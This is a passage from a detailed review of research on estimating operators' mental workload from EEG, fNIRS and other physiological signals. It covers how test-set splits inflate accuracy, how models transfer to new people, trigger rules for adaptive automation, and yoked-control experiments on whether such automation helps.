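Model A compares how signals vary together across electrodes with a typical pattern for each level. Model B learns the combinations of electrodes that best separate the levels, which gives it more freedom to fit accidental features of a recording. A designer who relied on the shuffled test would choose model B, which scored more than ten percentage points higher on it. In the test that most resembles live use, the two models were equal on average, and model A did better when the levels were close in difficulty. Some of the inflation could come from having more training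 data, since the first test used only one block of three. But training on two blocks instead of one added less than four points for either model, so the extra data is unlikely to explain most of the inflation.

*A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (Khan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. In the study, 38 people drove in a simulator and did a spoken memory task at three levels of difficulty. They were recorded with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), the light-based measure of brain oxygen that Matthews and colleagues also used. When the data were split randomly into training and test sets, the model's accuracy was up to 97 per cent for separate ten-second windows and almost 100 per cent for overlapping ones. For drivers it had not been trained on, the best accuracy was 56 per cent.

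Those figures exaggerate the effect of the split, because they come from different training settings. The best result for new drivers came from a model trained in large steps on separate 20-second windows. With the same windows and step size, and a similar way of selecting features, random splits gave about 67 per cent. Smaller steps seem to have helped the model memorise individual recordings, which raised its random-split score without improving its results for new drivers.

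Random splits do not always inflate accuracy this much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared ten models on 23 classification tasks and found an average accuracy of 59.9 per cent with trials shuffled and 58.6 per cent with consecutive trials kept together. Four tasks accounted for most of the difference. The researchers shuffled whole trials rather than neighbouring seconds of the same trial, which probably left the models less to exploit.

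Keeping all the samples from a block on the same side of the train-test split can also underestimate a model's accuracy. In White and Power's second experiment, 12 people read, listened or rested in blocks of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. The five-second blocks came in random order and supplied one sample each, so they gave a fair benchmark. For listening and rest, which were hard to tell apart, randomly splitting samples from the 60-second blocks mostly overestimated accuracy, by about 8 to 12 percentage points. Keeping each block together often underestimated it, by about 6 to 11 points. White and Power recommend reporting both figures, but they consider the lower one closer to what a live system could achieve, since a live system also has to classify blocks it has never seen.

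Many published accuracies are hard to interpret for this reason. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which 93 per cent of studies named their testing method but only 25 per cent explained exactly how they had divided the data. *Machine Learning Performance in EEG-based Mental Workload Classification across Task Types* (2025) adds that the field has no standard benchmark task, so the tasks used to test two models may differ greatly in difficulty, even if both models were tested properly.

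### New people and new days

In the results that Das and colleagues collected, models averaged 85.6 per cent accuracy on the people they had been trained on and 80.3 per cent on new people. The gap is small, but it doesn't reliably show how much accuracy falls with new people, because the first average comes from 44 studies and the second from 13 others, with different tasks and sensors. In McKendrick and colleagues' study, which allows a direct comparison, models scored about 0.91 within a task and about 0.81 on people left out of the training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every high-workload period ranks above every low one.

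Real-time estimates can be highly accurate for new people under favourable conditions. One study in the review reached 98.7 per cent with EEG, but it had only ten participants, all men, doing a simple memory task. Another, with fNIRS and 22 participants, reached 94 per cent for two levels of memory load and 80 per cent for more than two. Das and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally falls with more participants and more complex tasks.

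An average over new people can also hide failures. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a teaching example with EEG from 30 people, in which a model was right 71 per cent of the time on average for people left out of its training, but the figure for individuals ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. If a workload model varied this much, some operators would get useful estimates and others would get estimates no better than a coin toss. The designer could not tell which group a new operator belonged to without testing the model on that operator, so even a model meant to work without calibration would need some data from each person.

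A model can also be less accurate for the same person on another day. In one of the experiments that Schroeder and colleagues reanalysed, 29 people came back one and two weeks after their first session. Estimated accuracy was about 10 per cent higher when the researchers used only the first day's data than when they used all three days. The change of day may explain only part of this difference. Participants did all the repetitions of a difficulty level in a row on each day, so a model could identify the level partly from the time. The difference still shows that results from a single session can overstate accuracy, even when researchers keep blocks separate.

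Practice may change the signals over a longer period. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra et al., 2025) cites evidence that the fNIRS response at the front of the brain declines as people gain expertise. A lower workload estimate is correct if the work has become easier for them, but too low if they are only using different parts of the brain.

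### When the data no longer match the training

Machine-learning researchers call all these changes distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training data. In *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks*, Bhagat Smith and Adams (2024) distinguish a shift in the inputs, such as sensor readings, from a shift in the outputs, such as the range of workload levels. The relationship between inputs and outputs can also change.

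If all the readings have shifted by the same amount, like the drifting heart rates in Hogervorst and colleagues' experiment, recording a new resting baseline can correct them. But if a reading that rose with workload in the old task falls with it in the new one, as fixation duration might, a new baseline will not help, and the model has to learn the new relationship between the reading and workload.

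Full recalibration, with new recordings of easy and hard work, can handle both cases, but Diarra and colleagues note that the need to repeat it often may limit the use of EEG models at work. The calibration in Toulouse took only six minutes, but nobody can schedule three minutes of heavy traffic at the start of a controller's shift. The controller would have to calibrate in a simulator, and the calibration would be valid only if the signals were the same there as on the job.

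Other methods try to reuse what a model has learned from earlier people or tasks. Bhagat Smith and Adams assess them for a demanding case, in which a robot has to estimate a human teammate's workload on a task it has never met:

| Method | How it works | Judgement for unknown tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Trains on old and new data together to find features that look alike in both | Not viable, because most versions need data from the new situation during training |
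| Transfer learning | Trains on plentiful old data, then adjusts part of the model with new data | Not viable, because it usually needs a large model and many new examples |
| Test-time adaptation | Adjusts the trained model during use, without new labels | Uncertain, because there is little evidence for small models |
| Continual learning | Learns a sequence of tasks, often while trying to retain the earlier ones | Poor, because many versions need thousands of examples |
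| Meta-learning | Practises adapting to many people or tasks, so that a few examples are enough for the next | Possibly suitable, but requires a lot of computing |

Whether a method can be adapted to new people or tasks often depends mainly on how much new data it needs. Bhagat Smith and Adams call a method poorly adaptable if it needs more than 2,500 new examples of each class. With two-second epochs, each new operator would have to do at least 83 minutes of easy work and 83 minutes of hard work. They call a method highly adaptable if it needs fewer than ten examples.

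Meta-learning is meant to reach that lower number by training the model to adapt. In a common version, the software adjusts the model using a few labelled examples from one person or task, tests it on other examples from the same source, and uses the errors to improve the starting point for the next adjustment. After many rounds with different people and tasks, the model should need only a small adjustment for a new one. But somebody still has to label the new operator's examples, using a questionnaire or the difficulty of the task, so the problems with labels remain on a smaller scale.

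Bhagat Smith and Adams based these judgements on the general properties of each method and did not compare the methods on the same workload data. The judgements are also too pessimistic for many control rooms, where the task is known and only the operator is new. Das and colleagues report that a few studies have reached accuracies in the high 70s to 80 per cent for new people by combining large, varied datasets with domain adaptation. An employer with recordings from hundreds of controllers in the same job could plausibly do this too, but the method would be less useful to a designer with data from 12 students.

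### From the simulator to the shift

Most studies have not tested their models against these problems in real time. Of the 75 studies reviewed by Das and colleagues, 64 only analysed recordings afterwards. The other 11 estimated workload during the task, and seven of those used the estimate to change something for the operator and tested the result. One of the seven was the experiment in Toulouse, and another used a language model to guide the attention of eight pilots in a virtual cockpit. The results were often encouraging, but Das and colleagues describe the tests as small laboratory studies in specific fields. They suggest that building such systems is expensive and that designers worry about an unreliable detector triggering the wrong action.

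Physiological signals change outside the laboratory. Diarra and colleagues, who reviewed 35 studies of real or nearly real work, cite a finding that heart rate varies by up to 50 per cent in the field but by no more than 10 per cent in the laboratory. Someone with a resting rate of 70 beats per minute could therefore reach 105 in the field but only 77 in the laboratory. A threshold of 75 might separate easy from hard desk work in the laboratory but be exceeded for most of a working day. Diarra and colleagues also cite earlier work that found only weak correlations between laboratory and field measurements. The task may also feel different. *EEG-Based Mental Workload Neurometric* points out that people experience a different workload in a driving simulator than when they do the same thing on the road.

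Real work also adds stress, which can occur without a heavy workload but affects many of the same signals. Diarra and colleagues recommend measuring stress separately with a questionnaire, which could help researchers interpret a field study but would be too slow for a live system. Some signals may also stop responding at high workload, where distinguishing between levels matters most. In one air traffic control study that Diarra and colleagues describe, the fNIRS reading levelled off as the task became more complex, while the controllers' own ratings during the task kept rising.

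Diarra and colleagues nevertheless call most of the measures they reviewed reliable or effective for field use. Their evidence is mainly that a measure changed with workload in one or a few studies, which is much weaker than evidence that it can classify one worker's state from minute to minute. Alsanousi and Prabhu are more cautious. They found few evaluations in full operational use and warn that the accuracy seen in controlled studies may be the most that can be expected at work.

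Lost data lowers that limit further. In an assembly study that Alsanousi and Prabhu describe, only 27 of 33 heart recordings were good enough to analyse. Researchers can exclude the other six people, but an employer cannot leave nearly a fifth of its operators off a shift. Combining sensors makes gaps more common unless the model can work with some of them missing. If three sensors each deliver usable data 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are available only 73 per cent of the time. EEG is also harder to clean in real time, because independent component analysis may require a person to choose which components to discard.

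Comfort and preparation rule out some sensors. Surgeons have to keep their hands free and their equipment sterile, thick hair blocks the light that fNIRS needs, and a wireless sensor has to last the whole shift. Bhagat Smith and Adams exclude EEG and fixed cameras from their robot teams because people such as firefighters move through unpredictable surroundings. Consumer EEG headsets are easier to wear, and Alsanousi and Prabhu cite a real-world test in which the headsets' signals were usable for exploratory monitoring but worse and less stable than those from research equipment.

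### Who else could use the readings

Operators also have to be willing to wear the sensors, which may depend on what else their employer could do with the data. An employer could use a record of when a controller was overloaded to improve the rota, but could also hold it against that controller when deciding promotions. Diarra and colleagues describe a study by Cosić and colleagues that measured how much louder controllers' voices became under heavy load. Cosić and colleagues suggested that people whose voices changed less might be better suited to demanding jobs. Controllers who expected their data to be used this way would have good reason to refuse to be recorded.

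Deleting the data straight after each estimate would remove much of this risk, but it would also remove the recordings designers need to recalibrate the model for that person or find out why it failed. A compromise would be to keep the personal model on a device the operator controls and send the automation only the current estimate, though a series of estimates could still reveal a lot about someone's working day.

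The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text says that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, so the ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The text does not list mental workload as either an emotion or a physical state. Estimating how much mental capacity a controller is using probably does not count as inferring emotion, and a system meant to prevent accidents could also rely on the safety exception.

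It is less clear whether the Act permits a system meant to raise output in an office, especially if its labels come from the NASA-TLX, since one of the six scales measures frustration. Even a permitted system may fall under the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, which cover systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. Adaptive automation also allocates tasks, and may do so according to how a person is behaving at that moment, although legislators probably had in mind managers assigning work to staff.

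## How does a noisy reading become a decision to switch?

Even a model that works for new operators in a real control room produces fluctuating estimates of workload, so an adaptive system needs a rule for when those estimates justify taking over a task or handing it back. Requiring more evidence before each switch reduces mistakes but delays help for the operator.

### The parts of a trigger rule

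Suppose software estimates an air traffic controller's workload every second on a scale from 0 to 100. A complete rule might have these settings:

| Setting | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging window | Average of the last 30 seconds | Smooths out noise |
| On threshold | Automation starts above 60 | Defines too much workload |
| Confirmation | Three separate windows in a row must exceed 60 | Filters out chance readings |
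| Off threshold | Automation stops below 35 | Keeps it from stopping too soon |
| Minimum time | At least 60 seconds between switches | Limits how often the work changes hands |

IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, note that only a few studies of adaptive systems mention how the threshold was set. There is some evidence that it helps to wait for confirmation after a reading crosses the threshold before switching. Montgomery, in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared a fixed performance threshold with a rule that also required performance to keep changing beyond the threshold. The stricter rule led to better performance without heavy use of the automation. People also made fewer mode errors, such as acting as if a task were manual when it was automatic,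 but did slightly worse on a secondary task.

### How late is the decision?

Suppose the controller's workload jumps from 40 to 80, and the automation starts when the 30-second average passes 60. The average reaches 60 only when half the readings in the window come from after the jump, which takes 15 seconds. An overload shorter than that never triggers the automation. After a one-minute overload, the average also takes 15 seconds to fall back below 60. If the automation itself didn't affect the readings, the controller would get a minute of help, but the last 15 seconds would come after the overload had ended.

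The table applies the same reasoning to windows and response times from earlier studies, assuming a sudden change and a threshold halfway between the old and new levels. The skin row uses a one-minute count, and the last column adds a hypothetical requirement for three separate alarms in a row.

| Measure | Time for the signal to respond | Window | Delay to one alarm | Delay to three alarms | Sources |
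|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary-task score | Unknown | Fixed 60 s | 30–90 s after the score drops | 150–210 s | Kaber and colleagues |
| Heart rate | Under 1 s to over 5 s | 15 s | About 8–13 s | About 38–43 s | Shaffer and Ginsberg; Cao and colleagues |
| Skin responses | 1–5 s | 60 s | 31–35 s | 151–155 s | *Mutual Information between EDA and EEG in Multiple Cognitive Tasks* |
| EEG index | Under 1 s | 30 s | About 15 s | About 75 s | Aricò and colleagues |
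| Pupil size | About 0.5 s | Fixed 30 s | Up to about 30 s | About 60–90 s | Maggi; Aygun and colleagues |

For the four bodily signals, most of the delay comes from the measurement window rather than the body. Heart rate looks fastest mainly because Cao and colleagues used a short window, though their model was not very accurate with heart data alone. Heart rate variability would be slower. *Decreased Rmssd Algorithm*, documentation from the sensor maker movisens, describes a trigger that receives a new RMSSD value (a measure of heart rate variability) only once a minute. The trigger also predicts RMSSD from the wearer's movement, so it can ignore drops that physical activity explains.

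The pupil system reports high workload if the signal exceeds the threshold at any point in a 30-second period, which shortens the delay but makes false alarms from noise more likely. Suppose a calm operator's signal exceeds the threshold in 2 per cent of readings, and each period contains ten independent readings. The system would then report high workload in about 18 per cent of calm periods.

### Why most alarms can be false

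Suppose a controller is overloaded 10 per cent of the time, and a detector is right 75 per cent of the time in both states. Out of 1,000 readings, 100 come from overload, and 75 of those cause an alarm. The other 900 come from normal work, and 225 of those cause an alarm. Only 75 of the 300 alarms, or a quarter, are true.

Requiring several alarms in a row helps, if their errors are independent and the controller's state stays the same:

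| Alarms required in a row | Alarms that are true | Overload detected | False alarms during normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 6% |
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 1.6% |

Each alarm is three times as likely during overload as during normal work, so it triples the odds of overload. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 3 to 1 after three alarms. But a system that waits for three alarms in a row detects only 42 per cent of overloads that last three readings. It detects about 74 per cent of those that last six, though the help may come near the end of the overload.

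The real gain is smaller because consecutive readings are rarely independent. If a system updates a 30-second average every second, consecutive averages share 29 seconds of data, so three alarms in a row provide almost no more evidence than one. Separate windows avoid this overlap, but a loose electrode or poor calibration can still cause the same error in all of them.

*Real-Time Workload Assessment as a Foundation for Human Performance Augmentation* (Durkee, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that errors can persist from one reading to the next. Ten people each completed 15 five-minute trials of the MATB at different difficulties. A model using physiological, performance and situational data correctly distinguished high from low workload in 75.7 per cent of five-second periods. Averaging over whole trials raised this only to 82.7 per cent. Each trial contained 60 periods, so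 if the errors had been independent, averaging would have made the model right almost every time. The five-second figure is uncertain, however, because the researchers had only one NASA-TLX rating per trial and used information about the task to estimate how workload varied within it.

### What a wrong switch costs

Whether one alarm is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the operator is overloaded, switching is worthwhile when:

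*p* × cost of a missed overload > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false switch

After one alarm in the example, *p* is 0.25, so switching makes sense only if a missed overload does more than three times as much harm as a false switch. After three independent alarms, *p* is 0.75, and switching makes sense if a missed overload does more than a third as much harm. A system that highlights an aircraft on the display could therefore act on weaker evidence than one that takes over the aircraft, because a false switch would do less harm.

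IJtsma and colleagues had 18 students and staff from Delft University of Technology do a simplified air traffic control task, and varied how readily the system intervened. Their trigger was the number of "self-complicating" decisions, which are heading changes that create new conflicts between aircraft when a better option is available. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, the system suggested solutions to conflicts for 30 seconds. It carried out each suggestion unless the participant rejected it within 15 seconds.

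When a single decision was enough, the support was active 24 per cent of the time. Participants created fewer new conflicts and needed fewer heading changes than without support, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Some complained that the suggestions interfered with their plans, for example when they had knowingly created a conflict, intending to resolve it later. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more frequent support increased frustration and reduced acceptance, but neither trend was statistically significant.

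Their trigger could correctly detect a new conflict and still interrupt an operator who had it under control. A workload trigger could cause the same problem, because an estimate of high workload does not show what the operator plans to do next.

### Switching back and forth

Automation that reduces workload can cause itself to be switched off. Suppose heavy traffic produces a workload of 80 without automation and 40 with it, and the system uses a 30-second average with a single threshold of 60. The automation starts, the average falls below 60, and the automation stops. The workload then returns to 80, and the cycle repeats. Even with perfect readings and constant traffic, the system would switch about every 15 seconds.

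Separate on and off thresholds solve this only if the off threshold is below 40, the workload with automation in heavy traffic. The automation then stays on until the traffic eases and workload falls further. With an on threshold of 70 and an off threshold of 50, the same system would still switch about every 22 seconds. A low enough off threshold is hard to set if the estimate is noisy or the designer does not know how much the automation will reduce workload, so some systems also need a minimum time between switches.

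IJtsma and colleagues cite experiments in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals. More frequent switching improved performance but raised workload ratings. The division of work may also take a long time to settle. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart-rate and performance triggers and found no strong evidence that the level of automation stabilised within 30 minutes.

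Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, tested different minimum times for automation to stay on, using simulated operators who monitored information from unmanned vehicles. When modelled workload exceeded 24, the automation switched on to help detect changes on a map. In one scenario, average workload was 13.5 without automation, 8.2 with a one-second minimum, 5.5 with a ten-second minimum and 4.2 with a 30-second minimum. The ten-second minimum therefore achieved most of the reduction. But when automation stayed on longer, the simulated operators spent less time watching the map and detected fewer changes themselves.

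Lowering the off threshold from 22 to 10 made almost no difference in the same scenario, but how often the software checked workload seems to have mattered a great deal. With a two-second minimum, average workload was 11.6 when the software checked every two seconds and 6.9 when it checked ten times a second. This suggests many peaks in the model were very short. Rusnock's software could read modelled workload instantly and without error, whereas a sensor with a 15-second delay would miss such peaks. The best settings for the simulation may therefore work poorly in a real system.

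### What a high-or-low split loses

Most of these rules reduce workload to two states. With a threshold of 60, a system responds the same way to estimates of 61 and 95 but differently to 59 and 61. It also loses information about whether workload is rising or falling. Durkee and colleagues therefore designed their model to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, so that a system could follow gradual changes and decide whether to intervene.

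A finer scale is useful only if the estimates are accurate enough to tell its levels apart. The model's scores differed from the reference values by 35 per cent on average, and by more than 50 per cent for some participants. With errors that large, a change from 55 to 65 could easily be noise. A designer could instead use a few broad levels. For example, the system might simplify the display at moderate workload and take over a task only at high workload.

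Smaller changes in automation are not necessarily safer. In Lagu's experiment, the system either reallocated a function completely or partly changed the division of work. Partial changes triggered by heart rate led to about 114 per cent more errors than the other combinations of change and trigger, which did not differ significantly from one another.

### Choosing an algorithm and a cut-off

The workload model in *Enhancing The Effectiveness Of Human-Robot Teaming With A Closed-Loop System* (Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2018) shows how hard it is to choose a rule that suits different people. Teo and colleagues recorded 26 brain, heart and eye measures while people did one task (low workload) and two tasks at once (high workload). They then tested whether each person's change from low workload to a new condition resembled their known change from low to high.

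They compared four algorithms, first checking how well each one distinguished real high-workload data from random numbers. The table gives the difference in standard deviations:

| What the algorithm calculates | Difference from random data |
|---|---|
| Share of the person's "markers" that change strongly again | 1.09–1.35 |
| Overall distance between the two sets of changes | 1.34–1.52 |
| Number of measures that change in the same direction | 0.96–1.07 |
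| Whether the person's two most responsive measures change again | 0.57–1.29 |

A marker is a measure that changed by at least half a standard deviation between a person's low- and high-workload conditions. The index is the share of that person's markers that change strongly again, so if three out of four do, the index is 0.75.

The distance algorithm did best against random data, but in a more realistic test it ranked some conditions in the wrong order of similarity to high workload. For this test, the developers fed recorded data into a simulated adaptive system in two-minute windows, updated every 30 seconds. They chose the share of markers instead, with a cut-off of 0.62, because it gave the best balance between detecting high workload and avoiding false alarms.

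This cut-off is stricter for some people than for others. Someone with three markers needs two to change, but someone with five needs four. The rule may also miss many overloads. Only half the index values from matching high-workload conditions reached 0.57, so at most half could reach 0.62. In a later test, the model worked for new people doing a slightly different pair of tasks. It did less well when the developers raised workload by making events more frequent, so even a carefully chosen threshold may apply to only one kind of overload.

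### Predicting overload instead of detecting it

Predicting workload far enough ahead can make up for the detection delay. If detection takes 15 seconds, a system that could predict workload 30 seconds ahead would have 15 seconds to prepare the operator for a change. IJtsma and colleagues argue that this is especially useful in air traffic control, where a poor decision under pressure can create more work later.

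The simplest forecast extends the recent trend, but this magnifies noise. If two independent readings taken 30 seconds apart each have a standard deviation of 5 points, extending the line through them another 30 seconds gives a forecast with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Physiological workload estimates also may not give the earliest warning. In an informal analysis, Durkee and colleagues found that performance sometimes declined before their workload estimate rose.

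Forecasts based on planned tasks avoid these problems. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant for military helicopter crews who also direct drones. The assistant uses the mission plan to estimate the demand each upcoming task will place on eight mental resources, such as processing spatial information or speaking. If the combined demand exceeds a threshold, it predicts a workload peak. It can then direct the crew's attention to a problem, simplify the work or, in a critical situation, take over a task.

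In one simulated mission, a commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next part of the route. The assistant predicted that planning the scouting task while supervising another drone would cause a workload peak, so it had the planning software propose the task and accepted the proposal automatically. Pilots judged the timing appropriate in 78 per cent of the 45 interventions they reviewed with the researchers. But the interventions also included responses to neglected tasks and unexpected events, so this figure does not measure the accuracy of the workload forecasts. The study also did not compare the assistant with a system that only detected peaks.

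Like other task models, a forecast based on a plan misses surprises and differences between operators, so it works best alongside a measure of the operator. In the false-alarm example, suppose a forecast of heavy traffic raises the probability of overload from 10 to 50 per cent. A single alarm from the same 75 per cent detector would be true three times out of four, as reliable as three independent alarms without the forecast. If a forecast of light traffic lowers the probability to 2 per cent, only about 6 per cent of single alarms would be true. A system could therefore act on one alarm when the forecast is for heavy traffic and wait for more evidence when it is for light traffic.

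## Does switching automation on measured workload help the operator?

An adaptive system can estimate workload fairly well and follow a sensible switching rule, yet help the operator no more than if a timer switched the automation on and off. Many experiments cannot rule this out because they compare adaptive automation with no automation. Operators who get help some of the time will usually do better than operators who get none, even if the help comes at the wrong moments.

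### The same help at other times

Suppose an air traffic controller is busy for 15 minutes of every hour and makes errors at a rate of 20 an hour while busy and 4 an hour otherwise. Automation halves the error rate whenever it is on.

| When the automation is on | Errors per hour |
|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 |
| 15 minutes, at times unrelated to workload | 7.0 |
| 15 minutes, half of them in the busy period | 6.5 |
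| Exactly the busy 15 minutes | 5.5 |
| Always | 4.0 |

With a moderately accurate workload measure, the operator might make 6.5 errors an hour (third row), 1.5 fewer than with no automation. Switching automation on at random times would prevent 1 of those 1.5 errors, so the workload measure accounts for only the other 0.5.

A yoked design separates the two effects. The experimenter pairs each user of the adaptive system with another participant, the yoked control, whose automation switches on and off at the same moments. Both get the same amount of help and the same number of switches, but the timing depends only on the adaptive user's state. Matching the number of switches matters because frequent switching can improve tracking even when no sensor triggers it, as in the fixed-interval experiments that IJtsma and colleagues cite.

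Comparison with a yoked control does not show whether adaptive automation is better than constant automation. In this example, constant automation prevents the most errors (last row of the table), so an adaptive system would need some other advantage, such as keeping the controller alert enough to notice when the automation fails.

### Two yoked experiments

In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) used a yoked design to test the EEG engagement index. Thirty-six students did the MATB tracking task while counting occasional high tones among low ones. In the adaptive group, the index switched tracking between manual and automatic control. Each yoked participant received the switching schedule of someone in the adaptive group, and a third group received random schedules with a similar number of switches.

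| Average result | Adaptive | Yoked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| NASA-TLX score | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

These averages combine two 16-minute trials, one under negative feedback, where high engagement turned on the automation, and one under positive feedback. The adaptive group's advantage came from the negative-feedback trial, where its tracking error was significantly lower than in any other combination of group and type of feedback.

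The difference in workload ratings was even more striking. Statistics reported by Prinzel and colleagues imply that the adaptive group scored about 44 under negative feedback and 84 under positive. They give the group's scores as 72.5 and 87.7, but these are averages across all three groups.

The number of switches cannot explain this, because the yoked participants experienced the same switches without the benefit. Negative feedback produced an average of 69 switches, or one every 14 seconds. Under negative feedback, the adaptive group also counted the tones more accurately, and the tones produced a larger P300, which suggests that participants had more attention to spare. Neither measure was used to control the automation, so both are independent evidence of a benefit.

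However, each group had only 12 people, and the overall difference in tracking between the groups was barely significant. The workload ratings are also surprisingly high. The yoked and random groups averaged 88 for counting tones and steering about half the time, whereas no average for the hard version of the battery exceeded 77 in the review of MATB studies.

Switches every 14 seconds may be irritating when they are unrelated to what the person is doing. If so, the experiment shows that badly timed switching does harm, not that well-timed switching helps. A group that tracked by hand throughout would have helped to distinguish these explanations. An earlier experiment from the same research programme included that comparison and found that adaptive automation improved tracking by about 15 per cent, but it does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of having some automation.

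Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested the same index with more varied tasks. Forty students tracked a target, managed fuel, watched for failures that an automated monitor had missed, and had to remember the readings on several surrounding gauges. The index again controlled only the tracking, and half of the students were yoked controls. After excluding four people who could not do the tasks adequately, the researchers found no significant effect of adaptive automation on tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload.

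With only 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so its null result doesn't rule one out. The average NASA-TLX score was 58.6 in the adaptive group and 63.3 in the yoked group. If the groups were equal in size, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 16 points to an increase of about 7. That range excludes the 24-point difference between the groups in the earlier experiment, so the discrepancy between the two results is hard to attribute to chance alone.

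The tasks may explain some of the discrepancy. Tracking was most of the work in the earlier experiment, so automating it removed a large part of the load. Bailey's participants still had several other tasks when the computer took over the tracking. They could give their spare attention to any of these, and different people may have chosen different ones. The adaptive group did slightly better at detecting failures and slightly worse at managing fuel, but neither difference was significant.

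The baselines also differed. Prinzel and colleagues recorded the baseline while participants sat quietly, whereas Bailey and colleagues recorded it during 20 minutes of practice on the tasks. The same index value could therefore have counted as high in one experiment and low in the other.

Bailey and colleagues found one possible benefit, for people whose questionnaire answers suggested that they tend to trust automation too readily. Among the yoked controls, these people remembered fewer gauge readings than less trusting people did. In the adaptive group, the two types performed similarly. The researchers conclude that the EEG system helped the more trusting participants, but the significant differences they report are between trusting yoked controls and less trusting people, not between trusting people with and without the adaptive system.

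### Help for the people who trigger it

Teo and colleagues tested whether help works better when a person's own physiological signals trigger it, using their model with markers chosen for each person. Sixty-two students did the tasks from the 150-person experiment. They looked for changes on a map and, in the harder condition, also for threatening people in a video feed. The help was a beep each time something on the map changed.

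The software used the same two-minute windows as in the developers' simulation and turned on the beeps after three high readings in a row. They then stayed on for the rest of the 15-minute scenario. If nothing had triggered them after ten minutes, the system imposed them for the last five. The researchers compared each person's detection of map changes in an earlier session without beeps with the first five minutes of help:

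| Two tasks at once | Without beeps | With beeps | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered help (15 people) | 38.8% | 55.9% | 17.1 points |
| Imposed help (47 people) | 43.7% | 52.2% | 8.5 points |

The people who triggered the help improved twice as much as those who had it imposed, a significant difference. Teo and colleagues conclude that adaptive help was largely better than imposed help.

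But the participants' own signals, rather than random assignment, determined who was in which group, so the people who triggered the help may have differed from the others in ways that affected how useful the beeps were. They started almost five points lower than the others, although that gap was not significant (p = 0.105). With the beeps, they finished less than four points higher, which is also well within chance. More than half of the difference in improvement therefore came from the lower starting point. If some of those low scores were just bad luck, they would probably have risen without any help.

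A group that starts lower also has more room to improve, but that cannot explain the whole result, because the beeps recovered 28 per cent of the changes the triggered group had been missing and 15 per cent of those the imposed group had been missing. These 15 people might still have benefited just as much from beeps at any other time. Giving some of them the beeps on a random schedule would have tested this.

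The timing of the help could also have inflated the triggered group's score. The harder scenario began with five minutes of the map task alone, and the beeps could start after three. For anyone who triggered them that early, the five minutes of help would have included up to two minutes of easier work. In the single-task conditions, people detected about 65 per cent of changes even without beeps.

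The trigger also did not reliably distinguish hard work from easy work. Ten of the 62 participants set it off in a scenario that contained only the map task, compared with 15 in the scenario that added the video. Six people triggered it in both, nine only in the harder scenario and four only in the easier one. This difference could easily have occurred by chance. However, the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the harder scenario had only five minutes of dual-task work in which it could turn on the beeps, while the easier one had ten minutes of single-task work.

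In the easy scenario, triggered help did not significantly improve detection, and false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per person, while they fell slightly in the imposed group. In the hard scenario, the beeps also led people to identify fewer threats in the video and to misjudge more often what kind of change had occurred on the map. Measured workload in the imposed group rose slightly when the beeps began. Triggering this help by workload cannot do much good if the help mainly moves attention from one task to another.

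### Choosing what kind of help to give

A beep only helps the operator notice changes on the map, whatever is overloading them. *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* (Heard, 2019) instead presents an algorithm that estimates several kinds of workload separately, including cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical load. The robot system then responds to a particular kind. For example, a system like this might send text messages instead of spoken ones to someone whose auditory load is high. In a pilot study, the adaptive system improved task performance.

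An ordinary yoked control would not fully test this idea. Participants in that group receive help on another person's schedule, so both the timing and the type of help were suited to someone else, and either could explain worse performance. An additional group could receive help whenever their own workload was high, but with the type chosen at random. Comparing that group with the fully adaptive one would show whether estimating each kind of load separately is worthwhile.

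### Adjusting the difficulty of training

Two studies from December 2025 used workload estimates to adjust training in virtual reality. The systems made the task easier when the estimate was high, but also harder when it was low, so that the task stayed challenging enough to learn from.

van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, tested 15 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, most of them with little flying experience. The simulator had five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to thick fog with a bank of sloping cloud that looked like the horizon. In the adaptive condition, pilots started at level 3. After each two-minute flight, software classified their workload from EEG and moved them up or down a level. In the comparison condition, they simply went through levels 1 to 5 in order.

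The two conditions did not differ significantly in flying accuracy, NASA-TLX scores, engagement or simulator sickness. The classifier is a likely reason. The researchers had trained it on six other pilots and did not calibrate it for the new ones. It had also learned to recognise high workload from a spoken memory task, whereas the new flights became harder because pilots could see less. For five of the 15 pilots, its output was the same at every difficulty, so the adaptive condition would have moved each of them two levels in one direction and left them at the easiest or hardest level.

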